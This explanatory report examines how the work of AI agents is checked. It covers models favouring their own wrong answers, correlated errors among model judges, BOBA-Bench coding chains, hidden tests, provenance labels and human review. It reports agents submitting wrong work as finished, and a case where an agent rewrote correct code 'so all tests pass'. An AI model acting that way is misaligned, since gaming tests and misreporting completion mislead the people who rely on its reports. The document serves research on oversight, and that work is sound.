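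Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The researchers adjusted for the possibility that some models accept more answers in general and that some models' errors are easier to believe. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the reviewer had written it. Suppose a model accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers by others, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It would then accept about 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

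This can happen without favouritism, because a wrong answer is usually one the model found plausible when it looked at the image, and the model is likely to find it plausible again. When the researchers hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem from scratch, it repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases.

Asking a narrower question worked better. The researchers took an accepted answer and a rival one, and identified a visual detail that would distinguish them. They then asked the same model, in a new call, to describe that detail without seeing either answer. This test caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones.

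*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience with mathematical proofs. At first, one model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, and the checker often missed subtle flaws. The later system gives each stage of checking its own task, such as comparing the problem statement word by word or confirming that a cited theorem exists. With GPT-5.5 as both author and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17, so sharing a model did not make the review useless. With only 17 acceptances, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%, and that figure doesn't count good proofs that the checker rejected.

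In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model does better, reusing the 30 artifacts and Claude's earlier reviews. The new reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. With Claude's four conditions, this made ten conditions and 900 sessions.

Changing the model alone did not improve individual reviews. GPT-5.4's F1 did not differ significantly from Claude's in a new session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, scored below Claude's review in the old session. Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. With all runs pooled, both models found 41.2% of the errors that either found. The corresponding overlap within the same model was 52.2%.

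The benefit appeared when Song combined two reviews. Two new-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7% (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

Some of the gain from adding the other model may have come from its finding more errors, not just different ones. One new-session review by Claude found 27.1% of the errors on average. For the two models together to reach 56.7%, the other model must have found at least 29.6% by itself, or about 41% if the two missed errors independently. Two independent reviews at Claude's rate would have found about 47%, so Claude's two reviews, which found 42.7%, were close to independent on this test. When a reviewer finds only a quarter of the errors, chance strongly affects which ones it finds.

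In the experiment with extracted specifications, the reviewer's ability also mattered more than which developer had made it. The researchers tried five models as the reviewer of one assistant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All five helped, with gains ranging from 12.9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 39.9 for Kimi-K2.6, and more capable reviewers produced larger gains.

### Different models, same wrong answers

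Different models often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

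When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Any model that grades another's answers against its own lets its own mistakes affect the grades. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. It also can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

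Voting does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

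### How many reviewers a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey sampling converts shared errors into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. Suppose n reviewers make errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of reviewers has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If m independent reviewers would have an average with the same variance, σ²/m, then

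m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten reviewers with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many reviewers join, m can't rise above 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. It differs from ρ, which here measures whether two reviewers tend to be wrong on the same items. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions, independently, so 1% of questions are missed by both. Then ρ is zero, but if one wrong option is tempting, the models may still agree on 60% of the questions they both miss. With only two possible verdicts, such as "approve" and "reject", two wrong reviewers always agree, whatever ρ is.

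*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

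On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A firm can't tell which judge is best without known correct answers, so a panel can still be the safer choice when it lacks them. Agreement was still informative, since the judges were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. But nine independent judges of this quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

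*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. These errors can also mislead a statistical test. In one example from the paper, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for significance, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

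*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that, for average errors, the formula is exact only if the reviewers' errors have equal variances. The formula also describes an average, not a majority vote, and it leaves out any fixed bias, such as one caused by a note that every reviewer has read.

We can't tell from a high ρ alone what the reviewers share, because ρ also rises when some flaws are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones, and half of all flaws are hard. Each reviewer then misses 40% of flaws overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw 16% of the time. But two reviewers with nothing in common would both miss 25% of flaws, which gives a ρ of 0.375. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) gives the same warning about a related measurement. When one program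 graded eight answers to each mathematics problem, its errors had a correlation of 0.530, but some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. But items that people find easy may still be hard for models. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because removing a shared document won't help reviewers catch flaws that are simply hard to see.

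### Strong reviewers with different errors

Other evidence suggests that strong reviewers' errors overlap less. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,458 human-labeled questions about whether a research report or a coding agent's record met one specific requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

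The models made different kinds of errors. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Asking one judge repeatedly reduced errors up to about three to five votes, after which the remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made every time.

Strong reviewers make few errors, so their errors can overlap little even when the reviewers aren't independent. The three models' scores imply error rates of about 7% on research reports and 13% on coding. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, independent models would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The measured overlaps correspond to an error correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.2 on both tasks, so the three judges would be about as useful as two independent ones. Still, when one judge is wrong, a second is right roughly 70% of the time.

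The difference from Kohli's results may come partly from the tasks. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagreed about, where a model can count as wrong for giving a reasonable minority answer. The judges also differed, since Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o.

### Programmers working apart

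Software engineers faced this question long before language models, with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. As with repeated step checks, the gain depends on how rarely the programs fail together, and the method assumes that programs written separately fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions from two universities on a million tests each. The engineer Jack Ganssle reports that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this program. In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant,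 Knight and Leveson (1990) describe the individual versions as extremely reliable, but the versions still failed together far more often than chance would predict.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Nearly twenty years after the original study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults debatable. Extra versions can still help even if they don't fail independently, since a vote can correct the failures they don't share.

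Cost was once the main obstacle to the method. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. But all 27 of Knight and Leveson's versions came from one specification. A mistake in a specification ends up in every version that follows it faithfully, just as every reviewer who relies on the supplier table starts from "high risk".

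## Checks that draw on evidence outside the agent's context

An outside check uses evidence that the agent's context did not shape. To check supplier A's "high risk" rating, a clerk who had never seen the note could count every supplier's orders and late deliveries. The count would show that A and B are both late 2% of the time.

Most checks share something with the agent. The table orders five of them from the most shared to the least.

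| Check | What it shares with the agent | Likely result for supplier A |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote | Its reading of the task and the evidence | The tests confirm that orders go to B first |
| Another model's review of the finished work | The files and records the agent left behind | The script, rating and email agree with one another |
| Comparison with the original request | The wording of the request, including its omissions | The reviewer may ask why the agent looked at only one supplier |
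| Hidden tests, which someone else wrote and the agent can't see | The request, as the test author understood it | Made-up records in which only A delivers on time expose the fixed preference for B |
| Fresh measurement | The delivery database | Both late rates are 2% |

A check can move down this list if its inputs change. Babu and Indukuri's second model call worked partly as an outside check because its input omitted the false entry in the agent's history.

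### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when an agent works through a long series of coding requests and nobody checks the results. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. For each change, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a request based on the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different companies had to accept the wording, and the developers' code had to pass every hidden test.

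The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and continued from the project it had built so far. Hidden tests then checked the new feature and the earlier ones, but the agent never saw the results. A chain counted as complete if the final project passed every hidden test. Ten agents attempted each chain eight times.

On average, the agents completed 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. About 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without a mistake. A small, constant failure rate is enough to explain this. An agent that fails 5% of requests would complete all 20 about 36% of the time, and this kind of calculation came within three percentage points of the observed share of faultless first attempts for every model.

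In 38.5% of the first failures, the new feature passed all its tests, but the agent had broken something that worked before. Testing only the latest request would have missed these failures. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on cleo, a library for command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, markers that a programmer can attach to a function, each of which would register a command by itself. Request 9 was to make them work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were recent and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. All 41 visible tests of that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

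### Who wrote the code and whether anyone checked it

A later request could fail because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the code contains a mistake nobody noticed. To tell these apart, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request with two versions of the starting code, one written by the developers and one by the agent itself. Both versions had passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average only one percentage point lower on the agent's code. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' result for inherited code that passed all earlier tests. Cuadron and Gupta's comparison covers only work that the agents eventually got right, with retries.

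Unnoticed mistakes did much more damage. In a separate experiment, five models moved on to the next request after wrongly submitting one as finished. The researchers counted only failures of the next request's own tests, not failures carried over from earlier work. On average, the failure rate was 18 percentage points higher than after a verified request, or nearly three times as high.

Part of this rise could come from the requests themselves, since difficult requests may often follow one another. As a control, three of the models attempted the same next requests on the developers' code. The table gives failure rates in percent.

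| Model | After a verified request | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 | 30.4 | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9 | 29.3 | not tested |

The last two columns differ by 9 to 19 points, which is the better estimate of the harm done by the unnoticed mistake. For Fable 5 and Astra, harder requests explain about nine points of the original rise. Fable 5's remaining difference of 8.7 points could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 20.4. The control also used fresh conversations, whereas the runs after a mistake continued the old one, and two of the models ran with different settings.

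Starting a new conversation on the same broken code did not help. Compared with continuing the old one, it changed the failure rate by −1.2 to +4.1 points across the three models tested. The flaw was in the project's files, so it was still there when the new conversation began.

### Agents' own tests and reviews

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. A passing run added little evidence that a submission was correct, because 8.3% of submissions made after a passing run still failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. As with the inherited work in Li and colleagues' experiment, passing tests made unfinished code look complete.

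Writing tests from the request alone, without an implementation to copy, should bring in more outside evidence. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with four models. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the resulting test suites, so a firm that relied on them would often reject good work. The suites caught between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, but each of these figures comes from at most 20 projects.

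The researchers then asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, but they could run it and write tests. On average, they judged 53% of implementations correctly. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
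|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 |

Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three strict ones, all OpenAI models, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The strict reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but only 37–52% of other models'.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of what such a review is worth. Suppose 8.6% of submissions are wrong and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, reviews them at the rates in the table. Its approval lowers the probability of a mistake only from 8.6% to

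(0.086 × 0.77) / (0.086 × 0.77 + 0.914 × 0.922) ≈ 7.3%.

A rejection raises the probability to about 22%, which might justify a closer look but not an automatic reversal. Every wrong implementation was one that an agent had submitted as finished, so the test left out the mistakes that a reviewer would catch most easily.

### What an outside verdict can repair

In BOBA-Bench's standard setting, where every request starts a fresh conversation, Cuadron and Gupta also tested a minimal outside check. After a failed request, the agent learned only that verification had failed and had one attempt to repair its work before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Gains across the ten models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and three of those gains could be due to chance.

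The repairs also caused damage. The share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to the fresh conversation, in which the agent had to work out what it had built before it could fix it. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

In another setting, each of five models worked through a whole chain in a single conversation and received the message there. Completion rose by 8 to 16 points. The gains in the two settings are not directly comparable because the baselines and success criteria differ.

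Naming the failing tests helped more than the bare message. The table gives the percentage of failed requests that agents repaired in one attempt.

| Setting | Model | Bare message | Failing tests named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Same conversation | Kimi K3 | 29.5 | 46.8 |
| Fresh conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | not available | 28.2 |
| Fresh conversation | Kimi K3 | not available | 32.5 |
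| Fresh conversation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 44.5 |
| Fresh conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6 | 37.1 |

Persistent failures appear more than once in the fresh-conversation figures, because the message returned after every request while a test kept failing. Part of the gap between the settings may therefore come from harder cases.

Repeating the bare message was less efficient than naming the tests once. In the same conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 needed about three attempts to match the result of naming them. In fresh conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not match it in four attempts. But test names also reveal part of what the tests check, so an agent could write code that satisfies those tests and little else. The tests would then be a weaker outside check the next time.

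The researchers estimate that running the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing per check, and the median check took 16 to 17 seconds. These figures exclude writing and maintaining the tests, which the projects' developers had already done. A firm with a new task would have to pay for that work itself.

### When the outside evidence is wrong

Hidden tests can also contain mistakes. A model classified the causes of 4,787 failed requests in BOBA-Bench, and a second model reclassified the 1,733 cases that the first had left unresolved or attributed to the benchmark. The second model attributed 795 of these, about 17% of all failures, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. This figure is rough because no person checked the labels, and two model judges had chosen the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. In nearly all the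 1,733 cases, another model or attempt had passed the same request, so the tests were seldom impossible to satisfy.

An agent that receives a wrong verdict may damage correct work. Cuadron and Gupta tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a single conversation on 100 chains, varying how often the check rejected correct submissions. The agent completed 44% of the chains with no check and 60% with a perfect one. Completion fell to 58% when the check rejected one in ten correct submissions, and to 47% when it rejected half.

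False alarms did more harm in fresh conversations, where they could make a check worse than no check at all. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the same number of chains with no check, 76% with a perfect check, and 67% with a check that rejected half of its correct submissions.

Outdated evidence can mislead an agent in the same way. While working on lkml, a Python project, Fable 5 correctly changed how the program wrote certain records, as request 2 required. Two requests later, it ran the project's visible tests, which still required a colon that the new format omitted. The current request did not mention that format, but the agent put the colon back "so all tests pass" and broke two hidden tests.

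A fresh measurement for the purchasing agent could have the same weakness. Suppose the email about supplier A leads the warehouse to record A's deliveries to the hour and B's only to the day. A would then appear late more often, and every new query would show the same pattern. Comparing the database with the carriers' own records might reveal the problem, because the email did not influence how the carriers recorded delivery times. This takes more work than another query, and the carriers' records may also contain errors.

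### What provenance labels would have to record

Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and what was derived from it. A label that reads only "written by the purchasing agent" would not show that the rating of A is based on an unsupported note. A useful label would need at least the following fields.

| Field | Entry for A's "high risk" rating |
|---|---|
| Author and date | Purchasing agent, first session |
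| Inputs | The note about A and the query on A's late deliveries |
| Support for the inputs | None for the note; the delivery database for the count |
| Scope | No other supplier examined |
| Checks | Format only |
| Later uses | The email to the buyers and the second agent's choice |

With this label, a later agent could see that the note and the rating are one source rather than two. If the firm withdrew the note, its software could also find the records that depended on the note.

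The inputs are the hardest field to fill in, because a model's output doesn't show which ones it used. A cautious system could list everything the agent had read, but after fifty steps almost every record would depend on almost every file, and withdrawing one note would cast doubt on almost all the records. If the agent chose the relevant inputs itself, it might leave out the one that misled it.

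### Whether models heed the labels

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested whether labels change what models do. In each of its 450 tasks, a model chose the next tool call from a context that mixed authorised and unauthorised material. The researchers labelled the material separately for the tool and for each argument they examined, because a source can have authority over one and not the other. In one example, a user asks an agent to send Alice a contract. An old address for Alice doesn't affect whether to send an email, but the agent could enter it as the recipient instead of her current address.

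The main experiment added one statement to an otherwise sound context. The statement's wording and position stayed the same, and only a line describing its source changed, from trusted to untrusted. Across five open-weight models, changing that line altered the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases where the statement contradicted the right action and 1.7% of cases where it supported the right action.

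Most of the choices that changed when a contradicting statement was labelled "untrusted" were improvements: the label corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% wrong. It weakened the statement's influence without removing it. In four of the models, a contradicting statement lowered the model's preference for the right action, measured as a sum of log-odds, by 2.08 when labelled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labelled "untrusted".

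The researchers also tested an explicit rule about which sources the model could rely on. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices when the added statement contradicted the right action.

| Label on the statement | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Untrusted | 14.9 | 9.5 |

Without the rule, the label made only a one-point difference. The rule reduced errors under both labels, so attention to the source does not explain all of its benefit. With an untrusted statement, the rule lowered the error rate by 18.1 points for Mistral and by about 2 for each of the two Qwen models, while DeepSeek showed no clear gain. Some of the remaining errors would probably have occurred without the added statement.

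An unauthorised statement can also stay harmless until better evidence disappears. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags when it had both pieces of information and four when the researchers removed the authorisation. When they removed the old preference as well, it chose two again. In 2.4% of comparisons, an error appeared when the researchers removed the better evidence and disappeared when they also removed the unauthorised material.

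These rates come from artificial tasks and mostly from small or older models, so they don't show how often current agents ignore labels in practice. The labels were also just text in the prompt, and software could enforce them more strictly, for example by refusing to save a supplier rating that lists no comparison. But such a rule might block an urgent, justified warning, and someone has to decide which sources count for which decisions. Three outside annotators who applied the audit's written definitions agreed on only 67% of the labels.

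### Comparison with a clean run

Researchers use paired runs to measure contamination, and a firm could use them to test a suspicious item. It would restore the files to their state before the first purchasing session, remove the note about supplier A and run the task again. If the agent then looked up both suppliers and gave them the same rating, the note would be a likely cause of the original result.

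One rerun is weak evidence, because an agent's choices vary by chance. Suppose an agent rates A as acceptable in 50% of runs without the note and 20% of runs with it. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.2 × 0.8/n).

With 20 runs in each group, this is about 14 points, so a difference of 30 points would be just large enough to stand out from chance. The firm would therefore need 40 runs to test one note. It would also need to do the runs on a copy of the systems the agent can change, because otherwise the agent might send 40 emails to the buyers.

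The method works only if someone suspects the right item and removes whatever the agent derived from it, such as the "high risk" rating. BOBA-Bench's control avoided this problem by replacing all the agent's earlier work with the developers' code. Few firms have a trusted second version of everything an agent has produced.

A difference between the two runs also doesn't show which one is right. In the provenance audit, the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence and compared the model's choices with and without the unauthorised material. The choices differed in 24.6% of comparisons, about ten times as often as the harmful pattern described above appeared. In BOBA-Bench's control, the agents failed 6–14% of the requests even on the developers' code.

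### Staged disclosure

A firm can also limit what a reviewer knows at each stage. A forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking works this way. An examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the result afterwards but must document the change.

A reviewer of the supplier rating could work in a similar order:

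1. Read the manager's request and the delivery records of all suppliers, then record a rating for each.
2. Read the agent's ratings and explain any disagreement.
3. Read the note and the agent's reasoning, and record any change of mind.

If the reviewer is a model, each stage can be a separate call, so later material can't influence an earlier answer. The firm can also see from the record which information changed the reviewer's answer. If the rating of A falls only at the third stage, the firm knows that the note caused the drop.

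This takes more calls or more of a person's time, and someone has to choose the material for the first stage. If that person has read the warning about A and supplies only A's records, the reviewer starts with the same biased selection as the agent. A reviewer who is told too little can also judge badly, for example because they don't know that the firm needs a supplier with a particular safety certificate.

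An early judgement protects a reviewer from being misled only if the reviewer has good grounds for it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants recorded a first opinion before they saw a model's answer, but they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers later. They knew little about the subjects, so their first opinions may have given them little reason to resist those answers.

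### Human reviewers

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues also shows how a search for outside evidence can go wrong. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. After recording a first opinion, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without generative AI. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

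Participants were right on 74% of questions without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every answer without any research. After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They leaned towards the model less strongly in those cases, so the research had some value.

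Many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." How much such a failure should count depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer with probability c but never cast doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right is

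0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − c)).

If c is 0.8, this is 94%. If c is only 0.1, it is 77%, barely higher than before the search.

GPT-4's suggestions did little to make the search more effective. For the questions it had answered wrongly, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The study used an old model and simple forms of assistance, and its participants were not experts. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer, so the results don't show how their research would have gone without it. A buyer who knows the suppliers well might do better, particularly if she looked up both late rates before reading the agent's email.

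In software projects, many agent-written changes have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can inspect before accepting. In popular repositories, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by other agents, so about 16% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. Maintainers may have inspected some of the remaining ones without leaving a comment.

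Reviewers may also become less thorough with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people's early and late reviews of agent-written code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while their approval of human-written code fell. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the researchers interpret as more time in a queue rather than closer inspection. The researchers conclude that habit and a growing workload explain the pattern better than justified trust alone. The typical size of a change stayed the same, but size is a weak measure of quality, so better code from the agents could still explain part of the rise in approvals.

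Human review also takes a lot of work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more problems or that reviewers examined it more carefully.

According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and people to remain accountable. Researchers have linked these policies to more disclosure and longer review discussions. Disclosure is a provenance label that can prompt a reviewer to look more closely, but it is not evidence of whether the code works.
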